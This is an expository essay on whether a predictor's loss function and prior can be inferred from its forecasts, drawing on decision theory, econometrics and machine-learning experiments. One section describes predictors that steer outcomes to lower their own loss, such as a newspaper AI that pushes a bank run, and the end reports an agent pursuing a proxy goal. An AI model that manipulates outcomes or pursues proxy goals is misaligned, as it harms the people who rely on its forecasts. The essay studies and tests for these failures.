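We can learn more about some losses if the forecaster has to choose from a short list. Suppose it may only answer "heads" or "tails". Let F be the loss from wrongly forecasting heads, let M be the loss from wrongly forecasting tails, and let a correct forecast have no loss. Forecasting heads has an expected loss of F(1−q), and forecasting tails has one of Mq. The forecaster should therefore say "heads" when q is above the cutoff

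c = F/(F+M).

Lieli and Stinchcombe point out that yes/no forecasts can reveal only this cutoff. For example, a forecaster with F = 1 and M = 4 has the same cutoff, 0.2, as one with F = 10 and M = 40. (Lieli and Stinchcombe's 2012 formula swaps F and M, but their later paper with Grolmusz has them the right way round.)

The beliefs we see determine how precisely we can locate the cutoff. With a uniform prior, a predictor's probability of heads after ten flips can take only the eleven values (h+1)/12, where h is the number of heads. If it answers "tails" after six heads or fewer and "heads" after seven or more, the cutoff lies somewhere between 0.583 and 0.667. Wrongly forecasting heads is then between 1.4 and 2 times as bad as wrongly forecasting tails. To narrow this range, we would need to see the predictor's answers for beliefs between 0.583 and 0.667.

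The restriction separates some losses that give identical unrestricted forecasts. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, apply it to Patton's exponential Bregman losses, for which the cutoff is 1/(1−e⁻ᵏ) − 1/k. This is 0.582 for k = 1 and 0.719 for k = 3. After seven heads, forecasters with these two losses would both report 0.667 if any number were allowed. If they had to choose between heads and tails, the forecaster with k = 1 would say "heads" and the other would say "tails".

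Bregman losses become distinguishable when the forecaster must name a possible outcome, because the mean often isn't one. If the mean is 1.333 heads in two flips, the forecaster must choose another number, and the choice depends on φ. Squared error leads to a forecast of one head, while the exponential loss with k = −3 leads to two. Lieli and colleagues compare this to a stock analyst who has to recommend "buy", "hold" or "sell" instead of forecasting a return.

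Different losses for the same α-quantile remain indistinguishable. Some possible outcome is always an α-quantile, so restricting the forecaster to possible outcomes doesn't rule out its preferred answer. In the choice between heads and tails, every loss for the α-quantile has a cutoff of 1−α, whatever g is.

Lieli and Stinchcombe's main theorem shows that quantile losses are exceptional. It covers continuous losses on a bounded range that are zero for a correct forecast and positive for any other, and it requires forecasts to be possible outcomes. Outside a very small set of exceptions, two such losses that always lead to the same forecasts are multiples of each other. An observer who sees the forecasts made under enough different beliefs can therefore recover the loss, except for its scale.

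With three outcomes, a loss consists of six positive numbers, one for each way of being wrong. Each belief at which two forecasts tie gives an equation that these numbers must satisfy, and recovering them up to scale takes five independent equations. Under losses A and B, all three forecasts tie when the forecaster gives no heads and two heads a probability of one half each and rules out one head. Because this belief excludes an outcome, the ties give only four independent equations, which makes these losses exceptional. A small change to one of the six numbers would usually make the loss recoverable up to scale.

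Under the theorem, an observer can be sure of recovering any unexceptional loss only if the observed beliefs come arbitrarily close to certainty about each outcome and the set of possible outcomes also changes. Lieli and Stinchcombe construct a family of three-outcome losses in which one parameter affects the forecast only when the forecaster has ruled out a particular outcome. Lieli and colleagues accept that ordinary records of forecasts are unlikely to contain this much variation. If the observer assumes a loss with only a few unknown parameters, about as many suitably different beliefs as parameters are enough, but the recovered loss then depends on the assumed form.

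For unrestricted forecasts, Lieli and colleagues proved a weaker positive result. Given any smooth, convex loss, almost all other losses of this kind sometimes lead to a different forecast. The few that never do can still differ greatly in shape. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, conclude that trying to find the loss from forecasts and outcomes alone is futile, and recommend estimating which feature of the distribution the forecaster reports. Even this can fail if every distribution is symmetric, because the mean then equals the median and we can't tell from the forecasts which one the forecaster reports.

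The restricted tests are also difficult to apply to a trained network because the theory assumes that the forecaster applies the same loss to any list of options, and some networks can't. Of the three coin networks that give Laplace's forecasts, the two that use a table or a formula can only output 0.667 after seven heads. If an engineer adds a step that turns this into "heads" or "tails", the engineer is the one choosing the cutoff. The third network, which scores candidate forecasts, could apply its stored formula to just 0 and 1, and it would choose 1. So a restricted choice can reveal a network's loss only if the network can use that loss to compare new sets of options.

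### The budget forecasts

Economists have tried to estimate forecasters' loss functions from real forecasts. Earlier work usually assumed squared error and tested whether forecasters were rational. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005) instead assumed that the forecasts were rational and estimated the loss that would explain them. An earlier version, *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (2002), applied the method to IMF and OECD forecasts of government budget deficits in the G7 countries.

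One of the models is the quantile loss with g(x) = x. Each unit of error adds α to the loss if the forecast is too low and 1−α if it is too high. If the forecaster reports the α-quantile, a fraction α of outcomes should fall below the forecast, so an economist can estimate α from that fraction without knowing how the forecaster works. For some countries, the estimates suggested that the loss per unit of error was up to three times as large when the predicted deficit was too small as when it was too large.

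Lieli and colleagues showed how much this interpretation depends on the choice of g. They estimated α from data on the IMF's forecasts for France between 1980 and 2000, using g(x) = xᵇ for positive x and −|x|ᵇ for negative x. The original model has b = 1. The last row of the table uses their formula to compare two errors of equal size when the actual outcome is 1.

| b | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
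| Estimate of α | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| p-value for α = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Loss from forecasting 2, divided by loss from forecasting 0 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 14 |

None of the estimates differs significantly from 0.5 at the 5% level. If b = 1, the data show no clear asymmetry. But if b = 0.25, the forecaster's loss from the low forecast would be more than four times the loss from the high one, and if b = 3, the loss from the high forecast would be about fourteen times the loss from the low one. The data do not determine which value of b is right.

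The estimate of α does tell us roughly which quantile the forecaster reports. To infer the shape of the loss from it, we also need a reason to believe that b = 1, for example that only the size and direction of an error matter, not the level of the deficit. Lieli and colleagues found that studies of this kind usually don't argue for such an assumption.

### What imperfect inference reveals

When a predictor can report the exact probability or mean, its predictions don't show which proper scoring rule or Bregman loss it is optimizing. A predictor that can't report these exactly has to make some errors, and the loss determines which errors are least bad.

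Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, and an outcome has a true probability of 0.1 in the first kind and 0.6 in the second. A model with one adjustable number, a, must output a in the first kind of case and 2a in the second, so it can't match both probabilities.

Under squared error, the best a minimizes (a−0.1)² + (2a−0.6)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(a−0.1) + 4(2a−0.6) = 0, so a = 0.26 and the outputs are 0.26 and 0.52. Under log loss, the derivative is zero when

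(a−0.1)/[a(1−a)] + 2(2a−0.6)/[2a(1−2a)] = 0.

This simplifies to 4a² − 3.8a + 0.7 = 0, with solutions 0.25 and 0.7. The second would make 2a greater than 1, so a = 0.25 and the outputs are 0.25 and 0.5. Log loss gives relatively more weight to errors in the lower forecast, which pulls a towards 0.1.

An observer who knows the true probabilities and the model's limitation can therefore tell squared error from log loss from the value of a. The difference shrinks if the limitation matters less. In the next table, the second probability stays at 0.6 and the first changes.

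| True probability in the first kind of case | Best a, squared error | Best a, log loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2600 | 0.2500 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.2800 | 0.2764 | 0.0036 |
| 0.25 | 0.2900 | 0.2885 | 0.0015 |
| 0.30 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 | 0 |

In the last row, the model can output both true probabilities exactly, so every strictly proper rule leads to the same a. As the model's inference improves, we can learn less from it about the loss. This is a difficulty for the argument about implicit objectives, which assumes that the predictor infers well.

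The observer can learn only a little about the loss even from the imperfect model. For a general proper rule with weight w, the best a satisfies w(a)(a−0.1) + 2w(2a)(2a−0.6) = 0. If the observer sees a = 0.25, then w(0.25) must be 4/3 times w(0.5). Log loss and infinitely many other rules have this ratio. The observer would need many different imperfect fits to reconstruct the whole function w.

Patton proves the general point for forecasts of a mean. If some setting of a model's parameters gives the correct mean for every observation, all Bregman losses select that setting. If no setting does, the selected one may depend on the loss. In one of Patton's examples, an outcome equals x² plus random noise, and x is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. A forecaster wrongly uses a straight line to predict the outcome from x. The best line under the exponential Bregman loss depends on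 k:

| Loss | Best line | Forecast at x = 0 (true mean 0) | Forecast at x = 2 (true mean 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = −0.5 | 0.75 + x | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| squared error | 2x | 0 | 4 |
| k = 0.25 | −3 + 4x | −3 | 5 |

A negative k gives more weight to errors at low forecasts, so the line fits the curve better where x is small. A positive k does the opposite. But we can't always recover the loss from a wrong model. If x had mean 0, the best line would be flat at the variance of x for every k that Patton's formula covers.

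The choice of loss can also change how imperfect forecasters rank. Patton shows that all Bregman losses rank two forecasters in the same order if one has all the information the other has, neither makes estimation errors, and both use correct models. If any of these conditions fails, the order can depend on the loss. In data on US inflation, for example, Federal Reserve staff beat professional forecasters under squared error, and the professionals beat consumers. The rankings changed under Bregman losses that penalized errors in one direction more heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can also rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data.

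An observer has to know why a model makes errors to learn about its loss from them. In the two-case example, we knew that the second output had to be twice the first. Someone who didn't know this might conclude from the outputs 0.25 and 0.5 that the model had misjudged the probabilities, or that its loss rewarded moving forecasts closer together. Economists have the same trouble with biased forecasts. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann found that standard tests are poor at distinguishing an irrational forecaster from a rational one with an asymmetric loss.

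When a network's limitations do reveal something about a loss, that loss may have been used only in training. In the two-case example, the finished model only has to store the value of *a* set during training, then output *a* in one kind of case and 2*a* in the other. It doesn't have to compute a loss or compare two forecasts.

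## Recovering the loss when the prior is unknown too

An observer rarely knows a predictor's probabilities independently of its outputs. When both the prior and the loss are unknown, many pairs of prior and loss lead to exactly the same forecasts. A longer record of forecasts doesn't help tell these pairs apart, and neither does limiting the predictor to a short list of answers, because the prior and the loss affect the choice of output only through their product.

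### The exchange

Suppose there are finitely many states, and a predictor is Bayes-optimal for the prior π and the loss L. Pick any positive number c(θ) for each state θ. Divide the loss in each state by that state's number, and multiply the state's prior probability by the same number:

L′(θ, a) = L(θ, a)/c(θ)

π′(θ) = c(θ)π(θ)/Z

Here Z is the sum of c(θ)π(θ) over all states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the two lines together gives

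π′(θ)L′(θ, a) = π(θ)L(θ, a)/Z.

The factor c(θ) cancels, so the exchange divides the Bayes risk of all rules by the same number Z and leaves their ranking unchanged.

The same cancellation happens after the predictor has seen data. Given an observation x, the expected loss of output a is proportional to the sum of π(θ)f(x|θ)L(θ, a) over the states, where f(x|θ) is the likelihood. The exchange doesn't change the likelihood, so it multiplies the expected loss of every output by the same constant.

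We can also add any amount b(θ) that depends only on the state to the loss, since this changes the expected loss of every output equally. This is why training on (y−a)² favours the same forecasts as training on (θ−a)² in the coin simulation.

Setting c(θ) = q(θ)/π(θ) in the exchange turns π into any other prior q that gives positive weight to the same states. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, derives this result for choices among gambles. If a prior that gives every state positive probability explains a person's choices, a uniform prior explains them equally well, with utilities adjusted to match.

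Other explanations were easier to tell apart. The hedging predictor and the predictor with a prior for nearly fair coins agreed on ten flips but not on a hundred. Restricting the possible answers separated some Bregman losses. But two pairs related by the exchange agree on every record and every list of options.

The exchange cannot change which of two outputs is better within a single state, so no choice of c turns (θ−a)² into (1−θ−a)². A rule admissible under L is therefore also admissible under L′, and the complete class theorem applies to all these losses, giving a different prior for each.

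### Two explanations of Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule is Bayes-optimal for the uniform prior with squared error. Choosing c(θ) = θ(1−θ) gives a second prior and loss for which the rule is also optimal, with integrals replacing sums because θ is continuous. The new prior is Beta(2,2), with density 6θ(1−θ), and the new loss is (θ−a)²/[θ(1−θ)]. Beta(α,β) has density proportional to θ^(α−1)(1−θ)^(β−1), so the uniform prior is Beta(1,1).

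After h heads in n flips, the new posterior density is proportional to θ^(h+1)(1−θ)^(n−h+1). Dividing by θ(1−θ) removes one factor of each kind, so the best forecast a minimizes

∫ θ^h(1−θ)^(n−h)(θ−a)² dθ,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. A uniform prior with ordinary squared error leads to the same integral. Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = ∫ θ^(h+1)(1−θ)^(n−h) dθ / ∫ θ^h(1−θ)^(n−h) dθ = (h+1)/(n+2).

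Both predictors report 8/12 after seven heads in ten flips, but their posteriors differ. Under the Beta(2,2) prior, the probability that the next flip lands heads is 9/14, or 0.643. The second predictor, which uses this prior, reports a higher number because its loss penalizes errors more for strongly biased coins. An error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.04 for a fair coin and 0.111 for a coin with bias 0.9.

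Other choices of c separate the belief from the report much further:

| Prior | Loss | Probability of heads after seven in ten | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), uniform | (θ−a)² | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Beta(2,2) | (θ−a)²/[θ(1−θ)] | 0.643 | 0.667 |
| Beta(11,11) | (θ−a)²/[θ(1−θ)]¹⁰ | 0.563 | 0.667 |
| Beta(1,7) | (θ−a)²/(1−θ)⁶ | 0.444 | 0.667 |

The last predictor thinks tails more likely than heads, yet it gives Laplace's forecast after this record and every other.

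The loss in the second row has a natural interpretation. It is the squared error measured in standard deviations of a single flip, which has standard deviation √(θ(1−θ)) when its result is coded as 1 or 0. Two analysts could therefore both assume that equal errors are equally bad for every coin, but measure error differently and infer different priors. An analyst who assumes that an error of 0.1 is equally bad for every coin will conclude that the predictor has a uniform prior, while one who assumes this of an error of half a standard deviation will conclude that it has a Beta(2,2) prior.

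### Dollars and yen

The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave the best-known example of this problem in 1990. Suppose that tomorrow a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen. An agent is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays one dollar at a different one of these rates and nothing at the other two.

If a dollar is worth the same to the agent at every exchange rate, each of the three rates must have probability 1/3. But we can also describe the tickets as paying 100, 125 and 150 yen. If a yen is worth the same at every rate, indifference requires 100p₁ = 125p₂ = 150p₃, so the probabilities are 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703.

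| Exchange rate | Probability if dollars have constant value | Probability if yen have constant value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yen per dollar | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| 125 yen per dollar | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| 150 yen per dollar | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

Both descriptions fit every choice the agent would make between bets in either currency, so observing more of these choices wouldn't show which column is right. As Baccelli puts it, the probabilities vary with "the conventional choice of a numéraire", the unit of account.

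In 2013 Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane extended the argument to scoring rules. A strictly proper rule such as the Brier score is supposed to make forecasters report their actual probabilities, but the proof assumes that a penalty of one unit is equally bad whichever outcome occurs. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three possible exchange rates a probability of 1/3, values dollars equally at every rate, and must pay the Brier penalty in yen. A yen is worth 1 cent at the first rate, 0.8 cents at the second and 0.67 cents at the third. The same yen penalty therefore costs the most dollars at the first rate, and the best report is 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703. If the penalty is in dollars, the best report is 1/3 for each rate.

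A second forecaster, who believes the unequal probabilities and values yen equally at every rate, gives the same two reports. Changing the currency of the penalty changes both forecasters' reports but doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

### Rubin's axioms

The statistician Herman Rubin showed that rational choice doesn't require a separate prior and loss, even ones that observers can't find. In *Prior Bayes*, Rubin (2011) dates the result to 1947, although the full version appeared only in 1987. He starts from a consistent way of evaluating actions in each known state and shows that an action's utility when the state is unknown must be an integral of its utilities in the separate states.

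Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, describes this system as an attempt at a consistent approach that wasn't Bayesian. Rubin made the axioms as weak as possible, but Bayesian behaviour followed anyway. The axioms don't mention beliefs or even preferences. They concern a choice function, which takes any set of available actions and returns the acceptable ones, including random mixtures of actions. There are six:

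1. A set of one, two or three actions always has at least one acceptable choice.
2. Removing options while keeping the ones that were chosen doesn't change the choice.
3. If a random device will decide which of several problems a person faces, the person should choose in each problem independently of the others. Rubin called this the "nature isn't against you" axiom.
4. A structural condition deals with infinite sets of actions.
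5. A second structural condition makes choices vary continuously.
6. When the state is uncertain, a version of Savage's sure-thing principle applies. Roughly, an action that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.

The first five axioms give a utility function Uᵢ for each state i. It is unique except for its zero point and scale, so αᵢUᵢ + βᵢ describes the same choices for any positive αᵢ and any βᵢ. Adding the sixth axiom makes an action's overall utility a weighted combination of its utilities in the separate states.

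These weights need not be probabilities. If the person does have a prior πᵢ over finitely many states, the overall utility is the sum of πᵢαᵢUᵢ, apart from a constant. Choices determine only the weights wᵢ = πᵢαᵢ. A weight of 0.2 on one state could mean that the person finds the state improbable, or finds it probable but cares little about what happens in it.

Rubin expected this because of an analogy with groups. Moving from a known state to an unknown one has the same form as moving from one decision maker to several who must decide together. If there is no general way to compare the scales of different people's utilities, the same should hold for utilities in different states. abramdemski's description of the complete class theorem as a compromise between worlds, which could as well be people, supports the same conclusion. In the proof of that theorem, the prior is the normal vector of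 a hyperplane in the space of risks. Measuring the risk in one state in smaller units stretches that state's axis and changes the normal vector, but the hyperplane still touches the risk set at the same rule.

Rubin didn't see the lack of separation between prior and utility as a defect. People may still use a separate prior and utility, or add axioms that require them, but coherent behaviour needs only the weights. The random device is more disputed. Wechsler notes that Krantz and colleagues objected to this kind of assumption in 1971 because it brings in probabilities at the start.

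### Ways to separate the two

Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function, but this doesn't contradict the points above. The theorem requires the ranking of prizes to be the same in every state, which excludes someone who prefers an umbrella to a sunhat only when it rains. This requirement applies only to the order of the prizes, so the difference between a good and a bad prize may still matter twice as much in one state as in another.

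The probability is unique only if we also assume that a given prize has the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* calls this assumption "devoid of behavioral content", because it isn't implied by the axioms and no choice could test it. In Baccelli's example, someone is indifferent between a bet that gives x if an event occurs and y if it doesn't, and the same bet with x and y swapped. The event has a probability of 1/2 if differences between prizes matter equally whether or not it occurs, but 1/3 if they all matter twice as much when it occurs.

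Assuming constant value is the easiest remedy, and most applied work relies on it, but the analyst has to say what has constant value. Dollars and yen can't both have constant value when the exchange rate varies, and neither can errors measured in probability and errors measured in standard deviations.

A second remedy uses hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment fixes the state. Suppose a roulette wheel with known odds picked tomorrow's exchange rate, with even odds between the first and third rates. An agent for whom dollars have constant value would be indifferent between a dollar paid if the first rate came up and a dollar paid if the third did. An agent for whom yen have constant value would prefer the dollar paid at the third rate, and would be indifferent only if the first rate had a probability of 0.6. These preferences reveal the agent's utilities, which can then be used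 to infer its probabilities from its real choices.

The wheel would set the coin's bias to 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, and the predictor would give one forecast without seeing any flips. A predictor that minimizes ordinary squared error would forecast 0.7. One that minimizes squared error divided by θ(1−θ) would forecast 0.794, because that loss gives more weight to errors about the more biased coin.

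Such questions are hard to put to a person, because no wheel really sets exchange rates. The person has to set aside their actual beliefs and imagine others, and the analyst has to assume that the values behind the imagined choices also guide the real ones. Economists who accept only observed choices as evidence can't use the answers. Such questions are also hard to put to a predictor. A table of eleven forecasts has no input for the wheel's odds, and a more flexible network might combine the stated odds with its own prior as if they were just more data.

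A third remedy requires a decision maker who can influence the state. Suppose one act gives two states probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2. If we multiply the state probabilities by c₁ and c₂, they must still sum to 1 for both acts, since rescaling each act separately would change how the acts compare. The equations 0.5c₁ + 0.5c₂ = 1 and 0.8c₁ + 0.2c₂ = 1 have only the solution c₁ = c₂ = 1, so no exchange is possible. Baccelli proves the general version, which needs as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The proof assumes that influencing the state is equally burdensome for every act and that the value of a prize in a given state doesn't depend on the act.

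A predictor's influence over outcomes can also reveal terms in its loss that depend only on the state. For example, a predictor might choose which of two coins to flip, knowing that one is fair and the other always lands heads. Under (θ−a)², it can reach zero loss with either coin. Under (y−a)², its expected loss with the fair coin is at least 0.25, so it would choose the coin that always lands heads. The two losses lead to identical forecasts for a given coin, but only the second gives the predictor a reason to make the world more predictable. This remedy doesn't apply when the predictor's forecasts have no effect on outcomes, as in the coin example.

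Baccelli also shows that observers can sometimes recover the beliefs of agents who don't maximize expected utility. One such agent has a set of priors and judges each act by whichever prior makes it look worst. The prior it uses therefore depends on the act, which has the same mathematical effect as influence over the state. But the set of priors recovered from its choices may mix its beliefs with its dislike of uncertainty. Baccelli concludes that the problem remains unsolvable from choices alone for an agent with a single prior and no influence over the state, which is the case the complete class theorem describes.

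### Objective, data and prior as one unit

A related claim came up in a debate between abramdemski and other alignment researchers about how to define the problem of learned optimizers. One of them argued that an objective isn't well defined without a data distribution, and that the objective, training data and prior have to be treated as a unit because a change in one is equivalent to a change in another. The researcher noted that engineers use the same loss on different data sets and get systems that do completely different things. The main example was a classifier, where swapping "true" and "false" in the loss has exactly the same effect as swapping them in the data.

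The conclusion was that if there is no distinction between a bad objective and bad data, choosing the data is part of specifying what people want. The only problem to work on separately would be that the search for a good model is imperfect and something inside the model could exploit this.

The exchange between prior and loss makes part of this claim precise. A Bayes-optimal predictor's choice of output depends on the prior and the loss only through their product, so it makes no difference to that choice which of them a programmer adjusts. The swapped labels are a different case, because no set of positive factors c(θ) produces the reversed rule. For the coin, swapping heads and tails in the record of the eleventh flip does produce it, as does replacing (y−a)² with (1−y−a)². Swapping the labels alters the link between states and observations, so "data" in the claim covers more than a prior.

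abramdemski replied that one can, to a large extent, split the calculation of an expected value into probabilities and a value function, and that the probabilities raise a problem of their own. Statisticians usually judge a prior by its average error, which can be low even if a rare error is catastrophic. abramdemski also doubted that training always optimizes a well-defined quantity. Programmers often stop training early, for instance, because the resulting network works better on new data even though its training loss is higher. Another participant accepted that the three belong together but denied that this removes the problem of learned optimizers. Even with a fixed objective, data set and prior, many different models may score well, and people can't specify what they want precisely enough to leave only one.

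The product of prior and loss is enough to predict the coin forecasts as long as neither factor changes on its own. If the predictor with the Beta(2,2) prior and the weighted loss came to believe that all biases were equally likely, but kept the same loss, it would report 0.7 after seven heads. The predictor with ordinary squared error would still report 0.667. Separating the two factors therefore matters for predicting how a system would behave after learning something new about the world.

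### When the training data and loss are known

People who study a trained network have an advantage over economists because they can read the training code. In the coin simulation, the code draws biases uniformly and computes (y−a)². The network therefore seems to have a uniform prior and a squared-error loss, which would remove the ambiguity.

But the code describes the training process, and a different process could have produced the same network. Suppose a second programmer draws the biases from Beta(2,2) and divides each coin's loss by θ(1−θ). For a coin with bias θ, the average loss is then 1 + R(θ, δ)/[θ(1−θ)], where δ is the network's rule. Averaging over the coins gives

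average loss in the second simulation = 1 + 6r = 6(1/6 + r),

where r is the rule's Bayes risk under the uniform prior. In the first simulation, the average loss was 1/6 + r. The second is therefore six times the first for every possible setting of the network's weights, and so are all its slopes. If both programmers start from the same weights, compute the slopes from the whole distribution of coins, and the second uses a step size one sixth as large, every update is identical. The two runs end with the same network, number for number.

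Real training uses small random batches, so two such runs would diverge. But the divergence comes from chance in the sampling and doesn't reliably indicate which prior and loss the programmer wrote down. Engineers deliberately make this kind of exchange between prior and loss when they show a network extra examples of a rare case and reduce the weight of each one to compensate.

Reading the network's prior and loss off the code would mean assigning the same network a uniform prior in the first case and a Beta(2,2) prior in the second. The code is good evidence about which forecasts training rewarded, and together with the training loss it can support the conclusion that the network is close to Bayes-optimal. It doesn't show that the network contains that prior and loss as separate parts, or that one would stay fixed if the other changed.

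Even the network that scores thirteen candidate forecasts may not contain them separately. Under a uniform prior, the expected squared error of candidate a after h heads in ten flips is

(a − (h+1)/12)² + (h+1)(11−h)/1872.

Under Beta(2,2) with the weighted loss, the expected loss is this expression multiplied by 156/[(h+1)(11−h)], a factor that is the same for every candidate. A network that stores the first formula uses it to choose among outputs, so the network has a represented objective. But the formula depends only on the record and the candidate, and it contains neither a prior over coins nor a loss for each coin.

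## Testing which objective a model follows

Two objectives that lead to the same forecasts in one situation may lead to different outputs in another. For example, some losses lead to different outputs when a forecaster must choose from a short list of answers. An experimenter can also let the forecasts affect the outcome, present unfamiliar inputs, or change what the model believes about how people score it.

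### Letting the forecast affect the outcome

Suppose a predictor publishes a probability a that some event will happen, and people react so that the event happens with probability 0.2 + 0.6a. If the predictor publishes 0.8, the probability becomes 0.68. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A predictor that reports what it will believe after publishing therefore has to publish 0.5.

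A predictor that steers would instead choose whichever forecast gives the lowest expected loss, counting the forecast's own effect on the event. Under squared error, the expected loss is

(0.2 + 0.6a)(1−a)² + (0.8 − 0.6a)a² = 0.2 + 0.2a(1−a).

This loss is 0.25 at a = 0.5 and 0.20 at a = 0 and a = 1, so the self-consistent forecast is the worst one. Log loss grows without limit as a wrong forecast becomes more confident, so its best forecasts stay away from 0 and 1. The table also includes the less familiar proper scoring rule with weight w(p) = p.

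| Loss | Expected loss at 0.5 | Best forecast when steering | Probability of the event | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| squared error | 0.250 | 0 or 1 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.200 |
| log loss | 0.693 | 0.165 or 0.835 | 0.299 or 0.701 | 0.665 |
| rule with w(p) = p | 0.063 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.033 |

A passive forecaster would give the same forecasts under all three losses. To see where the difference comes from, write q for 0.2 + 0.6a and L(y, a) for the loss when the outcome is y. The expected loss changes with a at the rate

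w(a)(a − q) + 0.6[L(1, a) − L(0, a)].

Only the first term applies to a passive forecaster, and it is zero at a = q for any weight w. The second term appears because a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and it depends on the difference in loss between the two outcomes. It can therefore also reveal parts of the loss that depend only on the outcome. For example, adding 0.1 to squared error whenever the event happens doesn't change a passive forecaster's best forecast, but a steering forecaster would now prefer 0 (expected loss 0.22) to 1 (0.28).

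John McCarthy's 1956 account of proper scoring explicitly assumed that the forecaster can't influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) showed that without this assumption, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that every strictly proper rule has this weakness for some kinds of influence, even when only one forecast is self-consistent.

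Weaker influence also produces a measurable error. If the event has probability 0.7 + 0.2(a − 0.7), where a is the forecast, the self-consistent forecast is 0.7. A predictor steering to minimize squared error would forecast 0.767, making the event's probability 0.713.

A model can forecast accurately and still steer the outcome when more than one forecast would prove accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts the probability of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a predictor that was always accurate could still output 90% rather than 60% because the expected error is lower, making a run more likely.

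The test works only if the predictor knows how its forecast affects the event, and it may still fail to detect steering under some loss functions. For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed proper scoring rules under which a steering predictor's best forecast is as close as we like to the probability that results from making it. The stakes under these rules grow exponentially across the range of forecasts. They also proved that no rule can achieve this closeness in general for three or more outcomes.

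We also have to know how training treated the forecast's influence on outcomes. Suppose engineers repeatedly collect outcomes under the current forecast, then fit a new forecast to them, treating the outcomes as fixed. If the first forecast is 0.8, the next ones are 0.68, 0.608, 0.565 and so on towards 0.5, under any strictly proper loss. Suppose instead that a program stores a single number as its forecast, tries small changes to it, and keeps those that lower the average squared error. The number will end up at 0 or 1, even though it doesn't represent a loss.

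Introducing the influence after training would give better evidence that the predictor represents a loss. An experimenter could describe many new influences to the predictor and check whether it finds the best steering forecast for each. A table of eleven coin forecasts could not pass this test because it has no input for such a description.

### Inputs outside the training distribution

When forecasts don't affect outcomes, experimenters can look for inputs where two objectives lead to different forecasts. A record of a hundred coin flips distinguished the hedging predictor from the one that expected nearly fair coins.

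Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed that a model's loss on familiar inputs can reveal little about how it handles unfamiliar ones. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on strings such as aaabbb. These strings follow two rules: they have equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in these strings, and the loss on them is the same however a model continues the prompt. The researchers checked whether the models still made the numbers of a's and b's equal when continuing such prompts. They also trained some models on extra examples that continued such prompts with either equal or unequal numbers.

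| Training | Loss on new strings of the usual kind | Continuations with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| usual strings only | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| with extra examples, unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% |
| with extra examples, equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses of 0.0215 and 0.0223 in *Position* differ by less than the typical spread between training runs, but the models behave very differently on the broken prompts. Because the loss did not push the ordinary models to make the numbers equal, Reizinger and colleagues attribute those models' 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others.

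The same problem affects inputs that are possible but very rare. Reizinger and colleagues considered a predictor that can learn a new task from examples in its prompt. They proved that another predictor can have an average log loss arbitrarily close to the first one's and still fail to learn tasks this way, because long lists of examples are so rare in the training distribution. A predictor can therefore be almost Bayes-optimal on average but infer badly in particular cases.

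Other differences appear only after further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. They then taught each model to compute angles between lines joining cities, using examples in which all the cities were in the Americas or all were elsewhere. On new cases that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. The original loss predicted this accuracy poorly, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did best on the mixed cases. Training a poor model to imitate a good one's predictions made their predictions more similar but didn't help the poor model on the mixed cases.

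These experiments measured abilities, but researchers can also use unfamiliar inputs to test which goal a model follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, getting the coin and going to that place had earned the same reward.

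Failing to get the coin could also mean that the agent was lost. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests for this by scoring agents on both the intended goal and a proxy, in "distinguishing" levels where the two require different behaviour. Proxy scores were high where scores for the intended goal were low, which suggests that the agents were still competent and were pursuing the proxy. But the experimenters had to think of the proxy in advance and build levels that separated it from the goal. An agent that has only learned to move in one direction could also get a high proxy score without representing a destination.

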